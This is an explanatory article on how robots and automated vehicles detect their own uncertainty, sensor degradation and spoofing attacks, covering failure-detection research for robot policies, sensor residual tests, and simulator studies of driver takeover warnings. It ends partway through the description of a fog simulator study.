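# How Robots and Autonomous Vehicles Warn People of Uncertainty, Failing Sensors and Attack

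## What does a machine need to tell people when it is unsure, failing or under attack?

Robots, drones and automated vehicles use software to estimate where they are and what is around them. The software relies on data from cameras, radar, satellite receivers and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. When the estimates become unreliable, a person may need to know, because people can often do things the machine can't, such as take the wheel, get out of the way or order a stop. The warnings range from a chime or a dashboard icon to an alert on a screen in a distant control room. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, examine whether these warnings make anyone safer.

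Since January 2026, Czech law has let drivers of suitably equipped cars look away from the road and read, though not sleep, as long as they can take over within a few seconds, according to Auto.cz's *Samočinně po městě už letos, slibuje Mercedes-Benz. Zatím však jen v Německu* (2026). A driver might be reading on a Czech motorway at 130 km/h, or 36 metres a second, the maximum speed that a UN regulation now sets for such cars, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). Suppose the car has 90 centimetres of free lane on either side, and its estimate of its own position starts to drift sideways by ten centimetres a second. The steering corrects for an error that does not exist, the car slides towards the next lane, and its wheels touch the line nine seconds after the drift began. The figures for free lane and drift are only for illustration.

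The car could tell the driver to take over, display the reason, slow down and flash its hazard lights at the traffic behind, or alert a control room. Each of these signals has a recipient and a deadline, because a signal is useful only while the recipient can still act on it. A remote operator who answers after half a minute is too slow to help with a nine-second drift but fast enough for a delivery robot that has stopped at a kerb.

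A similar failure happened more slowly at sea. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of why people rely on machines, describes how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground, so the crew had enough time to act.

### Four conditions behind the same drift

A car can be uncertain even when nothing in it has failed. For example, if satellite signals bounce off noise barriers and roadworks have left two sets of lane markings, the software's best estimate of the car's position may be poor. Uncertainty comes in degrees, so a machine can in principle show it by degrees on an uncertainty display. But the information often never reaches the display. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of failures in robots and vehicles,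 observes that the modules for perception, planning and control rarely pass uncertainty to one another explicitly. A planner that receives a position without an error margin has no basis for slowing down or looking again, so the machine often continues when it should wait. It also can't show the driver how uncertain the position is.

Degraded sensing is the loss of sensor quality through dirt, weather, damage or interference, as when slush covers the front camera. Unlike plain uncertainty, it has a location and often a remedy, such as wiping the lens. The danger is that the machine's self-checks fail to detect the loss. NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency, is investigating a suspected failure of Tesla's Full Self-Driving to detect its own degraded state in poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. Despite its name, the software requires the driver's constant attention. The agency's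 file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the widened inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that the conditions include sun glare and fog.

A third explanation is that the control software is overcorrecting, which makes the car weave even though its position estimate is good. This is instability, meaning erratic behaviour in a machine's control or decisions. For a robot that balances on two legs or two wheels, instability also means being close to a fall. Cutting the power, the usual remedy, makes a wheeled cart harmless but may make a balancing robot fall on someone standing next to it. Ma and colleagues add that a small change in pose or contact can turn a safe movement into a hazardous one, so a warning cannot be based on a fixed list of dangerous movements and has to take the robot's present state into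 account.

Finally, someone on a bridge may be transmitting counterfeit satellite signals, which the car's receiver accepts as real. This is spoofing, a form of adversarial interference, which is the deliberate manipulation of a machine's inputs, software or communications. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a civilian drone that an attacker hijacked by spoofing, and notes that attacks on control systems can make a robot move erratically. A larger survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), links attacks on sensors to navigation failure and attacks on planning to unstable motion. Interference can therefore be the cause of uncertainty, degraded sensing or instability.

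Attacks differ from other failures because some leave no symptom that the machine can measure. Dirt on a lens blurs the picture, and software can measure blur. Jamming drowns a signal in noise and leaves a gap where the signal was. Competent spoofing, which imitates the real signal, causes neither blur nor a gap. If a car's uncertainty display depends on how well the satellite signals agree with one another, the attacker sends signals that agree, and the display shows high confidence while the car leaves its lane. A comparison with the cameras and wheel sensors might expose the forgery, unless the attacker has reached those as well. An attacker who controls the car's communications may also be able to suppress a true warning or send a false one.

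Drivers learn what to do in fog, and most have some idea of how to handle a burst tyre, but it is much less clear what they should do when they read "possible cyberattack". Presumably they should take over, but they may not know which instruments to trust, because the map, the lane display and perhaps the speed reading may all draw on the same corrupted data. A warning that names a cause but no action could well leave the driver worse off than a plain request to steer.

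### What the driver has to do

What the driver must do depends on the car's level of automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International, defines the usual levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises and watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the car does all the driving within set conditions, such as motorways in fair weather, and the person may do other things. At Level 4, the car also handles its own failures within its set conditions, so nobody needs to step in.

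The reader on the motorway is in a Level 3 car and is what SAE calls a fallback-ready user. This is someone able to drive who need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene"), the car's signal that a person needs to take over. The standard compares this readiness to hearing a telephone ring, which a person can respond to without having monitored the phone. In one of its examples, which is close to the case of the drifting car, a radar sensor fails and the car can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The car issues a takeover request, then drives on at falling speed for several seconds while the person gets ready. The definition gives no time more exact than "at least several seconds". The fallback-ready user must also respond, without a request, to obvious failures such as a blown tyre that pulls the car to the left.

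After taking over, the person may keep driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach that state unaided. In SAE's example, it turns on its hazard flashers, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. A Level 3 car may be able to do the same if an empty shoulder is available, but people can't count on it. If the person never responds, a last-resort function brings the car to a controlled stop in its own path. This does little to help the drifting car, which is already failing to stay in its path.

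SAE International names two occasions for these warnings: when the system fails, and when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. An attack doesn't fit either one well, because a spoofed receiver can be working as designed while the vehicle is on an approved motorway in fine weather.

Few drivers will receive a takeover request in this strict sense any time soon. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's 7 Series facelift, after the hardware, priced at €6,000 to €7,000, proved usable in too few places. Mercedes-Benz has left its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the updated S-Class. Accounts of its plans conflict. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* says the company will skip to Level 4, while Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* says it is still developing a new Level 3 version for speeds up to 130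 km/h. Carmakers are selling a growing number of advanced Level 2 systems, which don't guarantee the driver several seconds to take over. SAE's example of a failed camera in a simpler, Level 1 steering aid shows how abrupt a handover can be, with the malfunction message appearing at the same moment as the aid switches itself off.

### Recipients outside the driver's seat

A driverless vehicle has no driver on board to take over, so its signals go to people elsewhere, such as remote operators. SAE International distinguishes two ways these operators can help. In remote assistance, they advise the vehicle while it continues to drive itself. In one example, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, the operator brakes and steers in real time. In both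 cases the operator depends on what the vehicle transmits, so if the camera is faulty or its images are forged, the operator sees the same bad images as the software.

Passengers have no part in the driving, though at Level 4 they may request a stop. Bystanders usually can't even do that. A pedestrian beside a wobbling robot can step back or pull a child away, but to do so needs to know where the robot may go next, not which sensor has failed. The message "Satellite position disagrees with lane camera" might suit a remote operator but is useless to a pedestrian. Another vehicle could also use it if it arrived in machine-readable form. The car behind could then widen its gap or stop relying on the position that the drifting car broadcasts. Machines can react to such messages faster than any person, including when the messages are forged.

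### From detection to outcome

Between a fault and a safer outcome lies a chain of events, and every link has to hold.

| Link | In the drifting car | One way it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software finds a growing gap between satellite position and lane camera | Both sources agree on a wrong position |
| Signal | The gap passes a threshold and triggers a takeover request | The threshold is too high and the request comes late |
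| Noticing | The driver looks up from the book | Loud music covers the chime |
| Understanding | The driver realises that the car is sliding out of its lane | The driver takes the request for a routine one |
| Action | The driver steers back to the centre | The driver jerks the wheel |
| Outcome | The car avoids a collision | The correction comes after the car has crossed the line |

Suppose the software issues its request when the gap reaches 40 centimetres, four seconds into the drift. That leaves five seconds, or about 180 metres of road, before the wheels cross the line. The driver looks up within a second. But the message reads only "Take over" and the road ahead is empty, so the driver sees no reason to hurry. The driver spends the other four seconds putting the book away, finding the pedals and taking a relaxed hold of the wheel, and the wheels cross the line. An experimenter who timed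 how fast drivers looked up would record this drive as a success, while one who measured lane position would record it as a failure.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter from the US regulator to Tesla, concerns a potential failure to detect reduced visibility and to alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". Tesla's software could miss the reduced visibility, detect it but not alert the driver, or alert the driver too late. The investigation was still open when the agency sent the letter.

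Researchers score detection and signalling by hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a warning when the condition is present, a miss is no warning when it is present, and a false alarm is a warning when it is absent. A silent failure, meaning a fault or attack that the machine does not announce, is a miss from the driver's point of view. Hits and false alarms tend to rise together. If the engineers lower the car's threshold from 40 centimetres to ten, the driver gains three seconds, but ordinary variation in the satellite signal may set off the chime when the car has no fault.

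Noticing and understanding are parts of what psychologists call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The driver with the relaxed grip had heard the chime and seen the road, but did not know that the car was off centre or expect it to leave its lane soon. A message such as "Drifting left" might have made both clear, though it would have taken a little time to read.

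People's actions also depend on how much they trust the machine. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, here a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A person may trust an autopilot but not use it because they lack the time or find it too much trouble to switch on. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do at the wheel. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's abilities. Overtrust exceeds those abilities, as it seems to have done on the Royal Majesty, and distrust falls short of them.

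Lee and See say trust has low resolution when large changes in a machine's ability produce only small changes in trust, as when a driver relies on the car almost as much in slush as on a dry road. Functional specificity is their term for trust that distinguishes between a machine's parts. The ideal warning in the drifting car would make the driver immediately doubt its steering but keep trusting its brakes.

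## How can a machine tell that something is wrong with it?

Before the drifting car can warn anyone about its steering, its software needs a number that rises when the position estimate goes wrong, and a threshold for raising the alarm. Engineers can get this number from the neural network that makes the decisions, from a small extra program trained to recognise when a task is going badly, or by comparing one sensor with another. Comparing sensors suits cars and drones, which usually measure their position in more than one way. The other two methods matter most for robots that a large neural network controls directly. Experiments on these two methods mostly use robot arms, many of them simulated.

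### Confidence read off the model itself

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Some of these models compose a movement from tokens, symbols from a fixed vocabulary, as a chatbot composes a sentence. OpenVLA, for example, uses seven tokens per movement, one for each direction and rotation of the hand and one for the gripper. The network gives every possible token a probability and picks the most likely, so averaging the probabilities of the seven chosen tokens is an easy way to measure its confidence. But the average can hide a low probability for a single token. If six tokens have a probability of 0.9 and a wrist rotation has 0.3, the average is still 0.81.

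In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) examined whether this average can serve as an estimate of the robot's chance of finishing its task. They measured confidence calibration, or how closely a machine's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a robot is well calibrated, 80% of its runs with 80% confidence should succeed. They ran four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with 500 runs for each group of ten tasks. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the runs by confidence into 12 equal bins and averaged the gap between confidence and success rate. A bin with an average confidence of 90% and a success rate of 70% has a gap of 20 percentage points.

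For the models OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the error tended to be smaller where the robot succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA, which use more heavily compressed tokens, showed no clear trend of this kind. The same method can therefore give a usable figure for one robot and a poor one for another, so a designer has to check each model separately.

In the OpenVLA tests, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. Zollo and Zemel note that the probabilities apply to the next movement, not to whether the task will succeed. A robot that has just knocked over a wine bottle can no longer put it on the rack, but the network may still give its next movement a high probability. In one of their simulated runs, confidence dropped well before the arm reached the bottle, so a rule to stop when confidence is low near an object might have prevented the accident.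 In another, the same rule would have interrupted a grasp that succeeded.

Part of the error comes from the wording of the instruction. Zollo and Zemel used a language model to rephrase each instruction 20 times, calculated a confidence for each version while the robot followed the original, and averaged the results. This cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. The gains for the other models were smaller and depended more on which rephrasings were averaged.

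A badly calibrated score could still be useful if it reliably separated failed runs from successful ones. Separation is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50%. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) tested four token-based measures on simulated tasks held back from training, and their AUCs averaged between 54% and 62%. In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) found AUCs of 49% to 66% for one robot model and 77% to 83% for another, but the higher figures rest on only 26 failures in 600 runs. Token probabilities take very little computation, so they are worth trying, but these results don't justify basing a warning on them alone.

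### Disagreement between models

A network's probabilities are a poor guide to whether it was trained on anything like the current scene. An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same job, gives a more direct indication because the networks' outputs diverge when the scene is unfamiliar. Their shared training data push them towards similar outputs only on familiar scenes.

More training data would reduce this kind of doubt, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, but no amount of data removes aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup equally well from the left or the right. Sampling one network many times will produce both grasps, so the samples vary widely even though nothing is wrong. If two networks each split evenly between left and right, their predictions match, so an ensemble score, which measures how much the networks' predictions differ, stays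 low.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, applied the idea to models that produce movements without choosing tokens. A flow-based model starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a movement. At every step, the network calculates a velocity v, the direction and size of the next shift. The researchers fine-tuned one pretrained model twice on the same data, shuffled differently each time, and compared the two velocities along the way. Their score averages

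s/(1 − s) × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

over the steps, where s runs from 0 at the random numbers towards 1 at the finished movement. The weight s/(1 − s) makes disagreement late in the process count most. Under idealised conditions, they prove, this average equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

The comparison was informative even before the robot moved. Across three robot models, Römer and colleagues ranked ten simulated tasks by disagreement on the opening camera images and again by failure rate, and the two rankings correlated at 0.44 to 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. But running extra models slows each decision. In tests on a real arm, using two models added 89 milliseconds, making decisions take about one and a half times as long as without the check. Using four added 251 milliseconds, making them take about two and a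 half times as long. A faster alternative, which adds random noise to the weights of one model instead of training another, added 29 milliseconds but was about five percentage points less accurate than the pair.

Another way to save computation is to sample one model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, tried this on two sets of first-person kitchen videos, asking a commercial model to predict what the person would do next. They combined five answers in three ways, but on both sets the confidence of the top answer was better calibrated with a single answer than with any of the combinations. Consistency is a weak sign of accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

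### Setting the threshold

None of these scores has a natural alarm threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets one from past cases. An engineer records the highest score from each of n successful runs and sorts these n scores. If the engineer will tolerate a false alarm in a share α of successful runs, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, since 100 × 0.9 = 90.

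Suppose the robot completes one more successful run. If nothing systematic distinguishes that run from the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only the top ten places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. Lyu and colleagues give the full proof, which doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

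The guarantee requires the new case to resemble the calibration cases, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. An engineer who calibrates a robot on sunny afternoons has no guarantee for fog. The method also needs enough runs. With nine runs and a tolerance of 5%, the formula sets the threshold at the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist. Lyu and colleagues set the threshold to infinity in such cases, so the alarm never sounds. Ten runs, a common number in experiments on real robots, can't support a tolerance below one in eleven.

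The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it and miss every failure. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a detector catches failures.

### Detectors that watch a robot at work

Failures are hard to collect for such experiments because staging them can damage the robot and there are too many ways to fail. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore built their detector from successful runs alone. Their preferred score, logpZO, takes the compressed version of the camera image that the robot's own network computes and measures how improbable it would be in a successful run. They paired the score with a conformal threshold that changes during the task, because a score that is normal at a difficult moment may indicate a problem at the start.

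LogpZO's developers report that it did best among the scores they compared, but researchers with competing detectors got worse results from it. Those researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged, so guessing gives 50%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports 69% for logpZO. In the 2026 tests of flow-based models, it reached 64% and flagged 42% of the successful runs. Researchers may tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own, but there is also an obvious reason for the false alarms, since a robot can succeed even when its view is unfamiliar. A bowl of fruit in the background may look improbable without preventing the arm from stacking dishes.

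The 2025 paper by Römer and colleagues presents FIPER, a detector that tries to separate novelty from trouble by requiring two signs at once. The first is an unfamiliar view, which FIPER detects with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other was trained to copy its output on views from successful runs, so their outputs diverge when a view is strange. The second sign is indecision, which FIPER measures by generating a batch of possible movements and calculating their entropy, or how widely they spread over the available options. Entropy stays low when the movements form a few tight clusters, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, so a clear choice between two good options doesn't count as indecision. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm.

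The researchers tested it on five tasks. In simulation, robots sorted blocks into boxes, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped piece into place. Real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. To provoke failures, the researchers changed the size of the blocks, twisted the rope and moved the chair. The results depended heavily on the alarm rule:

| Alarm rule in FIPER | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged | Average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the maximum task length |
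|---|---|---|---|
| Either symptom, one fixed threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Both symptoms, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both symptoms, conformal band over the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both symptoms, one fixed threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |

The paper's headline result, the row with 91%, has no conformal guarantee. Its threshold limits false alarms at each moment separately, and a run consists of many moments, any of which could exceed the threshold. The conformal band does have a guarantee, yet it flagged 16% of the successes when Römer and colleagues averaged the results over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%. This is consistent with the mathematics, because the test runs included resized blocks and twisted ropes and the calibration runs did not. But it means the guarantee lapses quickly once conditions change, which is when a warning would be useful.

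The velocity comparison between two models is more cautious. The 2026 tests by Römer and colleagues covered simulated tasks and a real arm placing bowls and putting a toy brick in a drawer. The method reached a balanced accuracy of 72% and left 81% of the successes unflagged, which implies that it caught roughly 63% of the failures.

Researchers who collect examples of failure can train a detector on them directly. Gu and colleagues found that when a vision-language-action model was failing, the activity in its last layer tended to fall in the same region, whatever the task. Their detector, SAFE, is a network of one or two layers that learns to recognise that region. Its training runs must be labelled by whether they failed, but not when, and it adds less than a millisecond per decision. On simulated tasks it was not trained on, its AUC averaged 78%, compared with 74% for the best alternative.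 They also recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a real robot arm, and one version of SAFE again performed best. They plotted accuracy against the time of the alarm instead of fixing one threshold, so SAFE has no single detection rate to compare with FIPER's.

SentryVLA also reads the internal state of the model. Lyu and colleagues recorded that state during good runs, calculated its average and spread, and measured how far the current state lay from the average in units of that spread. In 600 simulated runs, their monitor flagged 156 of the 259 failures (60%) and only 3 of the 341 successes. False alarms were rare partly because they chose the threshold using labelled failures and a formula that penalised false alarms twice as heavily as it rewarded detected failures.

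Those runs all came from one group of tasks, in which the robot picks up and moves different objects. Lyu and colleagues compared several detectors on three other LIBERO groups and found that they did much worse. On unseen tasks that tested spatial instructions, the team's own monitor had an AUC of 58%, SAFE 51% to 56% and the detector of Xu and colleagues 55%. All of these had done far better on the object tasks, where SentryVLA's monitor reached 97%.

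How early the alarm comes is harder to compare. FIPER reports alarm times as shares of the maximum task length, so in a task with a one-minute limit, its 91% setting would raise a correct alarm after about 18 seconds on average. This doesn't show how many seconds remained before the robot dropped something. Gu and colleagues had people mark the moment when each simulated run went wrong, and concluded that SAFE can raise the alarm early, potentially before that moment. But in two of their examples with the real arm, SAFE raised the alarm late, after the robot had frozen in one and after the object had slipped from the gripper in the other.

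Lyu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of an alarm that came in time. They put an object beyond a real robot arm's reach. In all 20 runs without the monitor, the arm kept stretching until its built-in safety system stopped it. With the monitor, the robot paused before that point in 16 of 20 runs. But this was one contrived situation, and the arm could respond safely by holding still, which a car at 130 km/h can't do.

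A robot can also use a score to change what it does without alerting anybody. SentryVLA has a second component that generates ten candidate movements and picks the one it predicts to be closest to what a human demonstrator would do. This raised the success rate on the object tasks from 56% to 73%. Other robots stop and ask a person for help. All of these experiments measured the detector, and none shows how a person would have responded to the alarm.

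### Checking one sensor against another

A car or drone can often do without learned scores, because it has several sources for the same quantity. Its navigation software predicts the next position from the last one and from wheel movement or motion-sensor readings, then compares the prediction with a satellite position. The difference between the measured and predicted positions is the residual, r. Some difference is normal, so the software checks whether the residual is too large to be ordinary error.

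It does so by calculating rᵀS⁻¹r, where S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the residual usually varies along each axis and whether the axes vary together. The formula squares the residual and divides it by the usual variation, so an error counts for more in a direction where errors are normally small. SentryVLA's distance is the square root of an expression of the same form, applied to a neural network's internal state instead of a position.

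For example, a position on a flat map might have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres on each axis. The variance is 1.5², or 2.25, so the statistic is the sum of the two squared errors divided by 2.25. If the errors follow a bell curve, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the chance that it exceeds a value x is e^(−x/2). Setting that chance to 1% gives a threshold of 9.21. An error of 6 metres on one axis and none on the other gives 36 / 2.25 = 16, which raises an alarm, while an error of 1 metre gives 1 / 2.25 = 0.44, which is below the threshold.

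The software may run the test ten times a second. At that rate, a 99% threshold, with its 1% chance of a false alarm per test, would cause one false alarm every ten seconds on average if the readings are independent. To reduce that to one per 24 hours of driving, the engineer would have to raise the threshold to about 27. The test would then miss the 6-metre error, because only errors above 7.8 metres would trigger the alarm.

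At this level of precision, even the lower threshold is useless for the drifting car. When its wheels touch the line, the car is 90 centimetres off, but the statistic is only 0.36. An alarm at 40 centimetres would need a comparison with a standard deviation of about 13 centimetres, which a lane camera and a detailed map could provide. On a drone, the operator may make the comparison by matching the camera picture with a map.

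Tests that accumulate readings can detect faults that a single reading from an imprecise sensor would miss, because random errors largely cancel out over time and a constant offset does not. If the satellite position is always 2 metres too far to the left, a single reading gives a statistic of about 1.8, far below the threshold. If the software averages 25 readings, the standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.3 metres, and the same offset gives a statistic of about 44. Another common test keeps a running total of how far the residuals exceed an allowance, and raises the alarm when the total passes a limit. Both tests take time to detect a fault. At ten readings a second, the average needs two and a half seconds, and longer in practice because successive satellite errors tend to be similar and so cancel out less well.

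Small, gradual deviations can still go undetected, because the prediction depends on earlier measurements. After each reading, the software moves its position estimate part of the way towards the measured position and makes the next prediction from there, so the estimate follows a slow drift. Suppose the measured position drifts by ten centimetres a second, and the software takes ten readings a second and corrects a tenth of the residual each time. The residual grows to ten centimetres and stays there, while the position error keeps increasing. Averaging would eventually reveal such a small residual, but only after about 2,070 readings, or nearly three and a half minutes, when the position would be some 20 metres wrong.

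A vehicle's position estimate might drift because a sensor is slowly warming or because someone is deliberately misleading the vehicle. In either case, the vehicle can detect the drift by comparing the estimate with a source that the drift doesn't affect. For example, if the estimate drifted by ten centimetres every second, a lane camera that doesn't use the satellite position would show the gap growing at that rate.

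### Confident and wrong

Manipulated inputs can make a confidence score misleading. Li and colleagues note that small changes to what a camera records may cause a vehicle to misread a stop sign, and that errors in perception carry through to the vehicle's plans and movements. The network that reads the sign divides 100% of its probability among the signs it has learned, with no option for a picture that someone has tampered with. A change that makes the wrong sign the most likely option can also give it a very high probability. The software then has high confidence in a wrong answer, like the car with the counterfeit satellite signals.

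Ensembles offer some protection, since an image that misleads one network may not mislead another, but how much depends on how different the networks are. The pair in the 2026 experiments were built from the same pretrained model and the same data, which saves a lot of money but probably means they share many weaknesses. If both make the same mistake, they agree, and the score stays low.

Conformal thresholds don't help much here either. Their guarantee assumes that new cases arise in the same way as the calibration cases, but an attacker picks inputs because they are unusual in a way that helps the attack. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that any failure will be detected. A monitor that looks at the network's internal state might well detect a manipulated image if the image puts the network in an unusual state. The experiments above don't show whether it would, because they provoked failures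 with resized blocks, clutter, changed lighting and moved cameras, none of which adapt to the detector as an attacker could.

A comparison between sensors is harder to fool, but it loses its value when the sources aren't independent, such as when two position readings depend on the same satellite receiver. Its reliability depends on how many sensors an attacker or a snowstorm would have to affect at once, rather than on the total number on the vehicle.

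### Attack, fault or weather?

Suppose the sensor test returns 16 and raises an alarm. The satellite signal may have bounced off a building, the receiver may be faulty, or someone may be transmitting counterfeit signals. All three can produce the same 6-metre error and therefore the same 16. The calculation discards the error's direction and includes no information about its cause.

The robot detectors have the same limitation. SAFE and SentryVLA's monitor each reduce the robot's state to one number. FIPER keeps two, so an engineer can see whether the view was strange, the movements were indecisive, or both. That helps locate the problem, but fog, a cracked lens or a manipulated image could each make the view strange. None of these detectors tries to distinguish an attack from a fault or bad weather.

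To tell bad weather, a faulty sensor and an attack apart, a machine would need evidence beyond its anomaly score. Heavy rain usually affects the camera and the lidar together, as well as nearby vehicles. A faulty receiver stays faulty when the car drives on. Counterfeit satellite signals may disturb several vehicles on one stretch of road and disappear a kilometre later, although reflections from a tall building would do the same. Digital signatures can expose a forged message between vehicles, but they can't show that someone has tampered with the scene in front of a camera. A capable attacker also has good reason to imitate a common fault, because a fault leads to a workshop visit rather than an investigation.

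Software that pooled such evidence could show that some causes are more likely than others, which might be enough for a security team that can examine the records afterwards. A driver with five seconds left to respond can't use a list of probabilities. The sensor comparison can support a warning that the position is unreliable, and perhaps an instruction to steer. An experimenter can program a dashboard to display the word "cyberattack", but a real car would first have to determine that it was under attack.

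## Do displays of uncertainty help drivers take over safely?

Suppose the drifting car can calculate how reliable its position estimate is. Its designers could hide that figure and have the car issue a single takeover request when it passes a threshold. Or they could show the figure on an uncertainty display throughout the drive, so that the driver sees it getting worse. The display should give drivers more time to prepare, because someone who has watched the figure worsen may have stopped reading before the takeover request comes. But it only helps drivers who look at it, and looking at it takes their eyes off the road.

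Researchers have tested such displays mostly in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, some people get the display and others don't, everyone has a second task to keep them busy, and at some point the automation fails. The researchers time the takeover, but time to collision is a better measure of its safety. This is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. The lowest value during the manoeuvre shows how close the driver came to a crash.

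Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simple display, a schematic uncertain face that appeared in the instrument cluster when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision than drivers without it. They also seemed more aware of the situation and of the automation's fallibility. In the same year, Helldin, Falkman, Riveiro and Davidsson tested a finer scale of seven bars. According to the summary by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues in *Automation Transparency* (2019), drivers with the bars looked away from the road and did other things for longer than drivers without them, yet took over faster.

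### A single request or a falling gauge

In *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis from the University of Toronto, Hopkins (2019) compared a graded display with a takeover request, which neither experiment above did. She recruited 36 drivers aged 25 to 30 who had never used adaptive cruise control or automatic lane keeping, and taught them how both worked and where they failed. The simulator was part of a car cab facing three 42-inch screens. Drivers could do a task at their own pace on a tablet to the right of the dashboard. Everyone drove twice without a display and twice with one.

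Six seconds before the automation failed, 19 of the drivers got a takeover request, which was a picture of hands gripping a steering wheel and a two-second beep. The other 17 had Helldin's seven bars, which Hopkins moved from the dashboard to the driver's view of the road. The bars fell to level five 26 seconds before the failure, to four at 20 seconds and to three at 14 seconds. At six seconds they fell below a marked threshold to level two and turned orange, and the same beep sounded.

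Some failures had a visible cause that the drivers had learned to recognise, such as an intersection. Others came without any outside clue. The comparison below shows how the two displays performed in that second group. Hopkins counted a driver as having taken over once they switched off the lane keeping.

| Failures without a visible cause | Takeover request | Reliability display |
|---|---|---|
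| Hands on the wheel before the failure | 6% without it, 100% with it | 0% without it, 94% with it |
| Took over before the failure | 0% without it, 41% with it | 0% without it, 82% with it |
| Average takeover came earlier by | 1.8 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Average time outside the lane fell by | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

Drivers took over 2.2 seconds earlier with the reliability display than with the request (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.8 seconds). At failures with a visible cause, the advantage was 1.8 seconds, and drivers also steered more smoothly, turning the wheel through a range 8.5 degrees smaller. At failures without a visible cause, Hopkins found little measurable effect from the earlier takeover. Both displays cut the time outside the lane by the same amount, so most of that benefit seems to come from having any warning at all.

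The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a graded display from that of an earlier warning, because the reliability display was graded and gave its first sign of trouble 20 seconds before the takeover request. A single early alert might have worked just as well, and drivers would not have had to watch a gauge.

Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, studied an alert of this sort, which told people to prepare before the takeover request came. (This is Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze who led *Automation Transparency*.) Sixty people took part online, in simulated scenarios with different traffic and distractions. With the early alert, they gave higher ratings for notice time, how prepared they felt and how well the alerts worked, and they better understood the reason for the takeover request.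 Trust, fatigue and stress also affected the results less. The alert made it only modestly easier to switch away from a highly distracting task. These results are encouraging for an inexpensive design, but feeling prepared in an online study doesn't show that people could steer safely round an obstacle.

An early signal, graded or not, is possible only if the problem builds up slowly. Hopkins's bars began their final fall 26 seconds before the failure. The drifting car reaches the line nine seconds after its position estimate starts to go wrong, so a display that gave the same warning would have to start falling 17 seconds before there was anything to detect. Fog or dirt on a lens might give that much notice, but a receiver that suddenly starts accepting counterfeit signals would not.

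### A heartbeat in the fog

At Loughborough University, Kunze and colleagues sat 34 people in a mock-up of a Land Rover cockpit facing three projection screens. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) for 20 minutes while the participants searched for target shapes on a tablet fixed to the centre console. The researchers simulated fog at four densities, with visibility from about 1,000 metres down to 91. Fog droplets scatter lidar pulses, so thick fog is a realistic source of sensor uncertainty.

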